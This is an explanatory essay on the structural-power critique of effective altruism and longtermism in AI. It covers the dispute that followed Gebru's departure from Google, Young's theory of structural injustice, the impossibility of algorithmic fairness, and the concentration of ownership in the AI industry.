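# The social-justice critique of effective altruism and longtermism in AI, and its structural-power account of AI risk

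## Effective altruism, AI ethics and how the quarrel began

The social-justice critique of effective altruism is a set of arguments against effective altruism and longtermism, two connected movements that have shaped much of the research on whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe. Most of the critics study the ethics of AI or report on the industry. They explain AI's harms by the distribution of power: who owns the technology, who builds it, and whose words, pictures and labour go into training it. They argue that the two movements focus attention on the wrong dangers and so help the companies that do the harm. Many effective altruists answer that the critics misdescribe them, and that injustice today does not make a later catastrophe less likely. The quarrel reached a wide public between 2021 and 2023 and was continuing in the autumn of 2026.

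### What effective altruists and longtermists believe

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher who co-founded it, compared giving to investing when he explained the idea to Yascha Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*. He had once worked as a street fundraiser, and passers-by would often sign up to give ten pounds a month after a short chat. Nobody would buy shares in a company that way. An effective altruist compares charities as an investor compares firms, with help from organisations such as GiveWell. MacAskill estimates that a donor who chooses well can save a child's life for a few thousand dollars. The idea draws on the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that we would think badly of someone who let a child drown in a pond to spare a good suit, and that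 it is hard to see why distance should change the duty to help. MacAskill regards the basic idea as uncontroversial. He told Mounk that the real disagreements are about which causes, charities and careers are best.

Longtermism is one answer to that question. It holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and in its strong form that this comes before everything else. The argument is roughly that people who will live in a thousand years matter as much as people alive now, and that if humanity survives, there could be enormously more of them than of us. Some of what we do today affects whether they will live at all, and how well. Longtermists conclude that a person who wants to do the most good should pay close attention to whatever could cut the future short or spoil it for ever.

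Those things are called existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify under the second part of this definition, even if everyone survived it.

The three ideas fit together easily. Effective altruism ranks causes by how much good each hour or dollar does, longtermism includes future people in the count, and the count then tends to lead to existential risk. The ideas also have institutional ties. At a live event with Gebru, which Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the critics gave the example of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher they describe as one of longtermism's founders. His Future of Humanity Institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main organisation.

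Still, none of the three requires the others. An effective altruist can give everything to malaria charities and think that longtermism is a mistake. A longtermist can doubt that AI is the danger to worry about. And a person can fear extinction without being either. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, made this point in reply to Gebru, arguing that engineered pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI would deserve attention even if only the people now alive mattered. Suppose, for example, that a technology has a one per cent chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. Its expected toll (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is 80 million deaths, without counting future generations. Someone who accepts that estimate has a reason to act even if longtermism is wrong, though the critics attack the estimate too.

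### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent catastrophic failure or misuse of advanced AI. A typical problem is how to keep a system pursuing its developers' intended goals once it is too capable for them to check its work. Much of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most or all intellectual tasks, though researchers dispute the definition. Many safety researchers have ties to effective altruism, but many others do not. The movement's careers service, 80,000 Hours, recommends technical work in the field.

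AI ethics covers discrimination, surveillance, disinformation, working conditions and who is accountable for a system's mistakes. Its best-known studies examine products already on sale. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and the central figure among the critics, worked with Joy Buolamwini on *Gender Shades*, an audit which found that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on Black women than on white men. In 2019 Gebru and other researchers signed a letter asking Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police. According to TIME, her current institute studies both the industry's dependence on poorly paid and insecure workers, many of them in poorer countries, and the ideologies of the people trying to build AGI.

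Effective altruists have often distinguished AI ethics from AI safety by timing. On their Forum, posts about AI ethics sit under the topic heading *Near-term AI ethics*, which implies that ethics deals with the harm of this decade and safety with later harm. The critics would not divide the fields this way. Police use of face recognition could do harm for fifty years, and a company's control over a technology can outlast any particular product. The critics' work differs from safety work in the kind of cause they look for. Some Forum members dislike the heading's implication for their own reasons, and one post filed under it is titled with the claim that existential safety is not separate from near-term applications.

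### The label "AI for social justice"

The phrase comes from a short post on the same Forum. Its author had noticed growing hostility towards effective altruism and longtermism from what the post calls the "AI 4 social justice" community, and named four members: Gebru; Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who worked with her at Google; Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social and material costs of AI; and Karen Hao, a journalist who covers the industry. The author wrote that they see the risks of AI "through the lens of structural power". Structural power comes from a position in an arrangement of ownership, work and law, whatever its holder intends. The imbalance of power lies in who owns the technology, who builds it and whose data it learns from, and it appears in biased algorithms and in a loss of privacy and control for minorities.

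The post most likely dates from the first half of 2022. It cites an essay from October 2021, and neither the author nor the commenters mention the movement's scandal of November 2022.

The post that supplied the label drew only five comments, and its author conceded in the first sentence that there might be better names. A Forum user called TomWestgarth, apparently the author, claimed only to be "on EA's periphery" and to have some experience of technology policy in Britain. The author thought that the two groups ought to be natural allies, called the dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell from Google unfair, and asked how effective altruists might work with people like them. One commenter doubted that productive disagreement with Gebru was possible and suggested writing for the onlookers instead.

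The three questions summarize the critics' position fairly well, but they leave out the people the technology is used on. A man arrested because of a false face match may have had no part in owning the system, building it or supplying its data. The critics care about him at least as much as about the people the questions do cover.

The name "AI for social justice" came from an outsider, not from the people it covers. It has some basis, since Gebru's conversation with the Ford Foundation, *Making AI systems more just with Hilary Pennington and Dr. Timnit Gebru* (2023), appeared in a series called "Social Justice Leaders On What Matters". But her work is more often described in terms of power. In *Timnit Gebru* (2022), a news piece from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, her theme was how to break down the power structures that use AI to exploit communities. "Structural critics" is therefore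 a better name for the group.

The structural critics have no shared programme. Gebru and Mitchell come from computer science, Crawford from scholarship on technology and society, and Hao from reporting, so they rely on different kinds of evidence. After Google, Mitchell took a post at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while Gebru set up an institute outside the industry. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL, which groups effective altruism and longtermism with five other ideologies. Objections to the acronym do not apply to Hao's reporting. Many people in AI ethics belong to neither camp.

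### From Google to the Right Livelihood Award

Gebru joined Google in 2018 and led its ethical AI team with Mitchell. In 2020 she and five co-authors wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google-employed authors. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had objected to, and wrote that if the company would not tell her, she would discuss her last day at Google with her manager. Google ended her employment at once.

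Google says that Gebru resigned and that it accepted her resignation, while Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, added that she had submitted the paper without waiting for internal review and that it ignored relevant work on reducing bias and energy use. The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on whether a conditional offer to leave at some later date amounts to a resignation. In both accounts Google chose the day she left, which counts in Gebru's favour. Whether Dean's complaint about the paper is sound does not depend on how she left.

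About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and others signed a letter condemning the company. Google later dismissed Mitchell too, after she allegedly used automated scripts to search its internal systems for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. After an internal investigation, Dean announced changes to how Google would handle some departures and review papers on sensitive subjects.

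The affair gave the critics a case of their own to use in the later argument. Google owned the technology, employed the people best placed to study its faults, and could decide whether their findings appeared under its name. Gebru told MIT Technology Review in December 2020 that she had not had one holiday at Google without some dispute, and that the response to her warnings had been to try to silence her while the harm continued. One case can't establish how an industry behaves, but this one explains why the critics distrust research on AI's dangers funded by AI companies, including much safety research. A year to the day after she announced her dismissal, Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she intended as an independent counterweight to the large technology companies.

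Effective altruism had hardly figured in the quarrel until October 2021, when Torres, a former longtermist who was then publishing as Phil Torres, attacked longtermism in the magazine *Aeon*. According to the Forum post, the essay's main charge was that longtermists ignore structural injustice today and do not value the developing world. In January 2022 Gebru quoted the essay in a Twitter thread against longtermism and the field of AI safety. The thread had grown out of a dispute over people who compared sentient AIs with disabled people.

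On the Forum, a member asked for a kind and thoughtful reply and warned that personal attacks on a respected researcher would make the movement look bad. One effective altruist did reply, conceding that of course people should also work on the harm that technology does now. Another reader thought this concession was a mistake. This reader wrote that it was "not at all obvious" that such harm deserved the movement's effort, because poverty, factory farming and existential risk were larger or more neglected problems. The reader argued that it would be better to defend that ranking politely than to pretend that no conflict existed. The reader was setting priorities in the way Gebru had objected to. The disagreement was real, and the exchange took place before any scandal and before ChatGPT.

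FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was among the movement's largest funders, declared bankruptcy in November 2022. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in *Radical Philosophy*, recounts that its head, Sam Bankman-Fried, had known MacAskill since 2012. A month after the collapse, Gebru published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) in *WIRED*, and criticism that had mostly circulated among specialists reached general readers. In March 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems. Gebru, Mitchell and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on speculative dangers and overlooked the harm the industry was already doing. From then on, newspapers commonly described the debate as one between two camps.

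On 30 September 2026 Gebru received the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize founded in 1980 that journalists often call the "alternative Nobel". *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the foundation chose her and three other recipients from 200 nominations in 72 countries. The foundation honoured her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for technology rooted in justice and lived experience, according to Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026). This wording is close to the structural account, but the citation doesn't mention effective altruism or longtermism. The prize is evidence of Gebru's standing, which doesn't establish that her arguments are correct.

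Gebru herself made the connection to existential risk. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), broadcast the next day, she argued that the heads of the leading companies advertise their products as superintelligent when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable systems. She said they do this while lobbying to regulate themselves and so escape liability under existing law.

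Her remarks combine two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the structural account of AI harm is right. The second is whether, if it is, it counts against effective altruism and longtermism. Ownership and working conditions might explain most of the damage AI has done so far without weakening the case for guarding against extinction. Longtermism might also fail for reasons unrelated to who owns AI.

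## What it means to call an AI risk structural

Much of the writing on AI and structural injustice goes back to Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher who died in 2006 and whose examples were housing and sweatshops. She wrote in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of being deprived of the means to develop and use their abilities. The review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* quotes this definition and notes the unusual consequence that such an injustice can exist even though no particular person seems to wrong any other.

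### Young's tenant

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a lecture that preceded the book, tells the story of Sandy, an invented single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. She has to leave her home because a developer has bought the building to turn it into condominiums. A letting agent goes out of his way to help her, but she can only afford flats a long bus ride from the mall, so she spends her savings on the down payment for a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she finds a small flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, but the landlord requires a deposit of three months' rent, as is normal there. She no longer has the money and may become homeless.

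Sandy's trouble comes from the ordinary conduct of renters, buyers, lenders, developers and planners. Nobody in the story has cheated her. Nor is her trouble bad luck, like a lightning strike, because anyone who understood the city's housing market could have predicted that some people would end up like her. Young calls the result an injustice. She admits that some people would contest this, and in the lecture she assumes it rather than arguing for it. Someone who thinks every injustice requires an unjust person will disagree with her.

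A structure, in Young's sense, is a set of social positions that give people different options. Rules, habits, money and physical things such as old motorway routes keep the positions in place. The owner of an apartment complex has far more options than Sandy, though the owner faces constraints too. People also maintain a structure by acting sensibly within it. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because other people do, and their choices draw good schools and shops out of the city and leave its neighbourhoods worse off. A landlord has structural power because his position lets him demand three months' rent in advance, whether or not he wishes anybody harm.

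Young thought that responsibility in such cases can't be assigned in the usual way, by looking for the person whose act caused the damage. She proposed that everyone who contributes to the process shares a responsibility to change it, and that those with more power or privilege should do more. The review essay objects that she never explains what counts as contributing. It also defends blame, pointing out that the campaign against sweatshops succeeded partly because it blamed companies such as Nike, and that ordinary shoppers did not conclude that they had no responsibility themselves.

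This objection helps the structural critics, who, unlike Young, name culprits. Gebru, for example, accuses individual heads of AI companies. The review essay gives a reason to think that such accusations are compatible with a structural explanation.

### From housing to algorithms

In 2020 the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri suggested asking how AI shifts power. Suppose Sandy's next landlord buys software that scores applicants. An engineer would ask how many reliable tenants it rejects. Kalluri's question would also cover whether landlords can now reject applicants in a way the applicants cannot inspect or dispute.

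*Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (Balch, 2024) criticizes "algorithmic reformism", the practice of making an algorithm fairer, more transparent and more accountable without changing the arrangements around it. The paper takes its theory from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who distinguished state power (making and enforcing rules), economic power (using economic resources) and social power (getting people to cooperate voluntarily). On this view, social power would control the other two in a just society. Balch argues that in Western capitalist countries, economic power now controls state and social power, because a few large companies own what it takes to build the most capable systems. These companies also benefit when nobody understands how their products work, because they can protect trade secrets and blame a "rogue algorithm" when a system discriminates.

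Wright's theory specifies who should be in charge, which Young's leaves open. But to support the claim that reform has largely failed, Balch cites other critics and doesn't measure the effects of any particular reform.

Other writers reach similar conclusions from different starting points. The economist Maximilian Kasy, whose book is reviewed in Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025), argues that whoever controls data, computing, expertise and energy chooses the goals of AI systems. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), whose seven authors include Crawford, argues that pursuing autonomous machines that outperform people tends to concentrate decision-making in an engineering elite.

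### The argument in premises

We can set out the reasoning that these writers share as follows.

1. What a system does to people depends on who can decide its purpose, who can refuse it and who profits from it.
2. These positions are unequal.
3. Repairing the model leaves them unequal.
4. So repairing the model does not remove the harm.

Face recognition supports the first premise. The same software can unlock a phone or track a tenant. Parthasarathy and Katzman report in *Bringing Power In* that several companies responded to Buolamwini's audits by collecting more pictures of women and people with darker skin and retraining their systems. Cities have used face-recognition cameras to watch and police residents of public housing, many of whom are Black. A more accurate camera doesn't help a resident who objects to being watched. One effort to improve accuracy also caused harm when a Google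 contractor paid homeless Black men in Atlanta a few dollars each to play with a phone that photographed them without their informed consent.

Few people would dispute the second premise. Tenants do not choose the cameras in their hallways, and the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* lists only six main players in the market for advanced AI.

Arithmetic gives the third premise some support. Suppose a bank considers loans for two groups of 100 people each. In the poorer group 50 would fail to repay, and in the richer group 20 would. The bank's model flags 80 per cent of the future defaulters in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group would default. These equal rates seem fair, but a good borrower in the poorer group is four times as likely to be wrongly rejected. In that group the model flags 50 people, 10 of whom would have repaid, so it wrongly rejects 10 of the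 50 good borrowers, or 20 per cent. In the richer group it flags 20 people, 4 of whom would have repaid, so it wrongly rejects 4 of the 80 good borrowers, or 5 per cent.

If the groups default at different rates, no adjustment can make all three rates equal unless the model predicts perfectly. Researchers call this the impossibility of fairness. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that the dilemma is so troubling because "formal" fairness looks only at isolated decision points, leaving out the inequality that made one group poorer and what happens to people after the bank rejects them.

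The conclusion is still too strong. A harm can have several causes, and sometimes an engineer can end it by fixing one of them. Parthasarathy and Katzman describe the pulse oximeter, a device that measures oxygen in the blood and is less accurate on darker skin, so some patients who need oxygen may not get it. An accurate oximeter would end that harm even if the same companies went on making it. The distribution of power helps to explain why health ministries took notice of the fault only after 2020, although scientists had known about it for years.

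The premises therefore support a weaker conclusion, that repairing a model removes the harm caused by its errors but leaves the harm caused by its purpose and by people's inability to refuse it. Balch accepts something close to this, since the paper calls such reforms important but insufficient on their own.

### Bias, accident, misuse and the safety field's "structural risk"

Suppose a landlord fits a face-recognition lock to the door of a block of flats. If it fails to recognise Black tenants more often than white ones, its output is biased. If a software fault locks everyone out, that is an accident. If the caretaker uses the records to follow a former girlfriend, that is misuse. Now suppose none of this happens, but the landlord lawfully uses the records to find tenants whose guests stay too long, so that he can evict them and raise the rent. A tenant who dislikes the lock may move out,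 but would then face the same kind of search for a flat as Sandy. The structural critics would still object, because the landlord could impose the lock on tenants who could not refuse it.

In practice, bias and structure overlap. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, which uses health care as its example, treats AI bias as a form of structural injustice that exists when a system interacts with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. On this view, biased output is often a result of the social structure around the system.

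*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a test for telling some of these cases apart. It compares a live camera that reports crimes to the police with software that predicts crime from old records. Both may send more patrols to the same poor district. But film of a burglary would be evidence of a burglary in any society, whereas the paper argues that the old records have predictive value only in a society shaped by injustice. The test explains why predictive policing seems worse than the camera. It does not cover whether the district's residents agreed to either one, so a system can pass the test and still be objectionable on structural grounds.

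Safety researchers also call some AI risks "structural", but they mean something different. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, complained that their field sorted every danger into misuse, where people use AI unethically, or accident, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to also look at the incentives and competition that make a harmful step likely.

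Their main example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

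Zwetsloot and Dafoe also considered the reverse effect, of the technology on the situation. If AI helped one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second country might feel it had to strike early in a crisis. A war could follow even though the AI worked as intended and no one misused it.

Young's idea and theirs both explain how ordinary or well-meaning people can produce a terrible result, and why replacing one of those people might change very little. Rohin Shah, commenting on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, wrote that "structural" suggests to him a problem for which no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, which is also how Young could have described Sandy's eviction.

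The two ideas differ in what they count as the harm. For Young, the harm is that some people live under a threat of domination or deprivation while others gain options. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that competition pushes decision-makers into dangerous choices, and the victims might include the decision-makers themselves. Applied to the Uber crash, their approach leads to rules on liability and safety that bind every company. A structural critic would probably want those rules too, and would add that the people who used the road had no say in whether Uber tested cars on it.

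The boundary is blurry. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's list of structural effects includes monopoly, the replacement of workers and the loss of privacy, all of which the structural critics care about. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were both affiliated with a centre inside Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so researchers close to effective altruism were already arguing in 2019 that structural causes deserved more attention.

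### Three test cases

A police state buys a face-recognition system that is equally accurate for everyone and uses it to arrest people who attend protests. The harm comes from neither bias nor an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call it misuse, since they define misuse by ethics and not by law. The structural account also covers this case, because the government chose the system's purpose and the people it watches cannot refuse. It explains why better engineering would increase the harm, since a more accurate system would find more protesters.

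But this case is quite different from Sandy's, because someone is plainly in the wrong. The critics can say so using only the idea of structural power, without Young's claim that injustice can exist where no one does wrong. The case also counts against treating private ownership as the whole explanation, since state power dominates here and a public authority that owned all the computers could do the same thing.

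Next, consider a company whose hiring software favours men, and whose workers can veto any software the company uses. The veto doesn't protect the people the software harms, because they are rejected applicants, not workers at the company. If most of the present staff are men, they may even like the results. If the rejected applicants had the veto, we might expect them to reject the tool or demand a better one, and repairing the model would then be a good remedy. The first premise therefore needs to specify that the power to refuse must belong to those who bear the harm.

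New York City's law on hiring software, passed in 2021, gives outsiders a little more power. Companies must have independent auditors check their tools every year for bias by race and gender, and applicants can request the data collected about them. Parthasarathy and Katzman think the law defines the audit so loosely that companies will look for lenient auditors. Applicants could not refuse the software even if the audits were strict.

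The most difficult case for the structural account is an AI system that harms everyone equally, for example by killing every human being, including its owners. Nobody would end up with more power or more options than anybody else. Young's structures constrain some people while they enable others, so her idea does not fit this case if we look only at the result.

The structural critics can reply that if a few companies decided to run the risk and everyone else had no say, the decision was an exercise of structural power even though the outcome was the same for everyone. This is a good reply, but it covers only part of the problem. Suppose instead that all of humanity had voted for the project after a fair and well-informed debate, and a technical mistake had then killed everyone. The structural account would find nothing wrong with how the decision was made, yet the result would still be the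 worst disaster in history. A complete account of AI risk therefore has to include dangers that do not arise from inequality.

### Is the account too broad to test?

A claim that power explains AI's harms can easily fit any outcome. If a company ignores a complaint about its software, critics can say that it had the power to do so. If the company fixes the software, they can say that it did just enough to protect its position. Risse (2011), reviewing *Responsibility for Justice*, raised a related problem with Young's theory of poverty. He agreed that social structures shape people's lives, and thought that even her conservative opponents should accept this. But that point settled very little, because the argument about welfare was mostly about facts, such as why people become poor and which programmes help them escape poverty.

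Some researchers have replied by narrowing the idea. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) chooses a theory of just distribution, then checks how far a system's decisions depart from it and whether the departures form a pattern across social groups. Anyone with the right data can do this. Applied to housing, the method might show that single mothers get fewer flats than other people with similar incomes. It would not show who had set the deposit or whether the mothers could have challenged it, which is much of what Young wanted to know.

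*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) keeps more of her idea. It starts from the puzzle of why inequality persists in American schools, jobs, lending and housing even though discrimination by race or gender is illegal there. The paper builds a mathematical model in which a chain of decisions can produce injustice although nobody is to blame at any single point. One can then leave the predictions alone and change how much they affect people's lives later on. In the bank example, this might mean ensuring that a rejected borrower can still rent a flat. The model's results depend on its assumptions, which only evidence from real lenders could confirm or refute.

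The weaker form of the structural argument also makes a prediction. Suppose two housing authorities install equally accurate cameras, but only one lets its tenants vote to remove them or restrict their use. If the first premise is right, the tenants with the vote should suffer fewer evictions and arrests over trivial matters. If many such comparisons showed no difference, the critics would have to give up the premise for this kind of system. Risse's objection is therefore a good one against the general claim that power matters, but it doesn't defeat the more specific claims the critics could make.

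### Does it tell an engineer what to do?

An engineer can lower an error rate within days, but she can't redistribute ownership of the computing industry. If no smaller change would be enough under the structural account, the people who build AI may reasonably ignore it.

The critics offer practical advice. In a podcast conversation published in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the scholar Jenna Burrell recommended traditional engineering, in which people build a tool solely for a specific problem, such as diagnosing a disease. She argued that such tools are easier to understand and control. Engineers can follow this advice, but a narrow tool can also serve a bad purpose, as cameras do in a police state.

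Balch uses the example of a food bank that wants an algorithm to share out its food. The researchers begin with a program that serves as many people as possible by giving nearly everyone a tiny portion. They can make it fairer, have it explain its decisions and let people dispute them. They can then involve the people who use the food bank, find out which groups it serves badly, and ask whether another way of distributing food would reduce hunger more than any algorithm. These steps are quite definite, but the final stage, asking what changes would make the world more just, is no longer an instruction for engineers.

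In at least one case, engineers have shifted power with an ordinary piece of software. Computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University went to community meetings in Pittsburgh and heard residents complain about pollution from a nearby factory. According to Parthasarathy and Katzman, officials had paid little attention because the residents could not produce enough data quickly. The team built a system that combined residents' reports of smells with smoke images, air measurements and wind data, and changed it as the residents asked. Federal officials agreed to review the factory's compliance with the rules, and later that year the owner announced that the factory would close. We can't tell from one success how often this works, or how much the software contributed to the closure.

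Other proposals are meant for institutions. Naudts (2024) uses Young's ideas about democracy to propose procedures through which people can express their needs and be heard in the digital world. Legislators and managers would have to do this work more than programmers, which fits Young's view that people with more power should do more. The theory isn't wrong just because others have to act on it, though engineers might find that frustrating.

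The objection does have force where an engineer knows what she ought to do but lacks the authority to do it. Balch admits that a deadline set by a funder or an employer may leave no time for the better questions. Gebru and Mitchell were in a similar position at Google. Parthasarathy and Katzman propose that teams working on equity in AI should report directly to the chief executive, with long-term funding and protection for whistleblowers. The teams' concerns would then be more likely to be heard, but the chief executive could still reject them.

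## Who owns AI and who builds it

Ownership lets a chief executive overrule an ethics team. The structural critics think it also gives a few companies power over their customers, scientists elsewhere and legislators. The AI Now Institute, a research group whose 2018 report Crawford helped to write, wrote in 2023, "There is no AI without Big Tech." "Big Tech" usually means Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft.

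### From chips to laws

The reasoning starts with the hardware needed to train a large model: thousands of specialised chips running in data centres, which very few companies can pay for. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had large data centres because they sell cloud services, which means renting computing power to other businesses. When OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to train large models, they had to rent computing power from these companies, which were also their competitors.

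The cloud companies could then set the terms. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) describes the deal between Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI got computing power at a fraction of the usual cost, and in return it promised to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud and gave Microsoft a share of its future revenue. By 2025 OpenAI could also buy computing power from others, but Microsoft still took 20 per cent of its revenue, on top of what OpenAI paid it for computing. Companies can also use their control over data to set terms. In March 2023, according to AI Now, Microsoft threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers developing rivals to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

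A company with a good model still has to reach the public. Microsoft sells the software that most offices use, and Google runs the dominant search engine. A US federal court ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly over search. Google has since put its Gemini model into its search results, so people use Gemini without having chosen it. A rival has to persuade them to go somewhere else.

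The same companies influence research through their investments. In 2023 they supplied two-thirds of all investment in generative AI start-ups. AI Now thinks the most direct way for most small companies to make a profit is to be bought by one of these large companies. A founder who needs money therefore has a reason to work on what they might want to buy, even if nobody forbids other research.

The evidence about prices is more mixed. AI Now accepts that AI models are becoming cheaper and more alike, and its best examples of rising prices concern electricity. American utilities offer data centres special rates and may charge other customers more to make up the difference. In Georgia, six rate increases in less than two years raised household bills by 37 per cent. AI Now blames data centres, although fuel and new power stations can also raise bills.

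State legislators have also helped the companies. Indiana exempts data centres from sales tax on electricity for up to fifty years, while residents pay 7 per cent. A large data centre might spend $493 million a year on power, so the state would give up about $34 million a year, or $1.7 billion over fifty years. In Virginia, legislators from both parties proposed several bills in 2025 to control data centres and share their costs fairly. Only one passed, and the governor vetoed it. A political committee linked to the industry's lobby gave state legislators more than $100,000. We can't tell how much the donations mattered, since legislators may also have wanted the jobs.

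Governments in poorer countries have even more reason to want them. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta, Facebook's owner, because it wants outsourcing work. The petitioners in the case include the son of a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed during the Tigray war after he was attacked in Facebook posts. They allege that Meta's algorithms spread such posts.

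In all these places, officials fear that the company will go elsewhere, but the threat may be weaker than they think. AI Now quotes a Microsoft executive responsible for choosing sites who could not think of one decision that had depended on tax incentives, and it concludes that American states have more bargaining power than they use. Part of the companies' power over law therefore comes from officials' untested belief that they will leave.

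### The size of the industry in 2026

AI Now reported that the largest technology companies spent more than $180 billion on data centres and related equipment in 2024 and expected to spend another $300 billion in 2025. For 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of $725 billion, 77 per cent more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the three months to late July 2026, including $89 billion from data centres (Fortune, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, 2026). In September, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion in funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, 2026),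 though investors might not accept that valuation.

These sums would make it hard for a newcomer to compete, but they do not guarantee that the same companies will always win. The AI Now Institute (2025) found that the list of key players had hardly changed in two years, although a new group of challengers had seemed ready to disrupt the market at the start of 2023. OpenAI, one of those challengers, has since become a giant, which could not have happened in an entirely closed market. But it relied on Microsoft's computers and money, and the chief executive of Inflection, another challenger, left for Microsoft, where he now runs the AI division.

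*Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom*, by the campaign group Balanced Economy Project, extends the argument to the financiers who pay for data centres. The group says that an alliance of technology companies and financial firms has driven the boom, rather than ordinary customer demand. AI Now similarly regards AGI as central to the technology companies' pitch to investors.

### Hao's comparison with empire

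In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao argues that companies such as OpenAI resemble colonial empires. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Decolonizing the Future* (2025), she said she first noticed the pattern in 2019, when she found companies going to poorer countries for cheap labour and data with weaker legal protection. In South Africa, for example, face-recognition companies collected facial data from large numbers of Black people after critics complained that their products worked badly on dark skin.

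In The Diplomat's *Why AI Companies Are Modern Day Empires* (2025), Hao lists the features that she thinks AI companies share with empires. They claim resources that belong to others, including the data of people who never consented, and they exploit a great deal of labour. They also control the production of knowledge, partly by employing the scientists who would otherwise study them. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, she added that each company presents itself as the good empire, which must win because a bad one would otherwise destroy everybody, and that the British told a similar story about the Dutch.

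The comparison is useful because it connects disputes that people usually discuss separately. One was over water in Chile and another over labour in Kenya, but the decisions in both came from California. The Chilean residents were fighting a Google data centre that would have drawn on one of the country's few public sources of fresh water during a drought. Nobody with authority came to see them until their opposition got the attention of headquarters in Mountain View.

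But AI companies can't tax people, imprison them or send an army, powers that made the old empires hard to refuse. Hao answers with the East India Company, which began as a trader, gained economic and then political leverage in India, and ended up ruling it. This example shows that a company can become a government, but not how likely OpenAI is to become one. Many mining and clothing companies also take resources and pay low wages, and they aren't usually called empires. The third and fourth features, control over science and a mission to save humanity, make AI companies look more unusual.

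### What machine-learning researchers value

If companies control the production of knowledge, the effects should appear in what researchers write. Kalluri, who had proposed asking how AI shifts power, looked for such effects with Abeba Birhane and others in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2021). They studied the 100 most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the field's most prestigious long-running conferences. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and noted every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. If a paper praised its method for being fast, for example, they counted this under efficiency.

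Of the 100 papers, 96 valued performance, 89 generalization (working well on new data), 88 building on past work, 85 quantitative evidence, 84 efficiency and 77 novelty. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The researchers also looked at how each paper justified its project, and found that 68 did not mention any need in society, 17 named one without explaining how the project was connected to it, 11 explained the connection to some extent and 4 did so rigorously. One paper discussed possible harm from its work, and another mentioned that there might be some.

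The findings about justice and harm are more reliable than the exact ranking of the technical values. Two people separately annotated 40 of the papers and agreed 87 per cent of the time about the values in a sentence, but annotators can easily agree by chance when most values are absent from most sentences. On a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45, which the researchers call moderate. They agreed more on the two questions about society's needs and possible harm (0.60 and 0.79).

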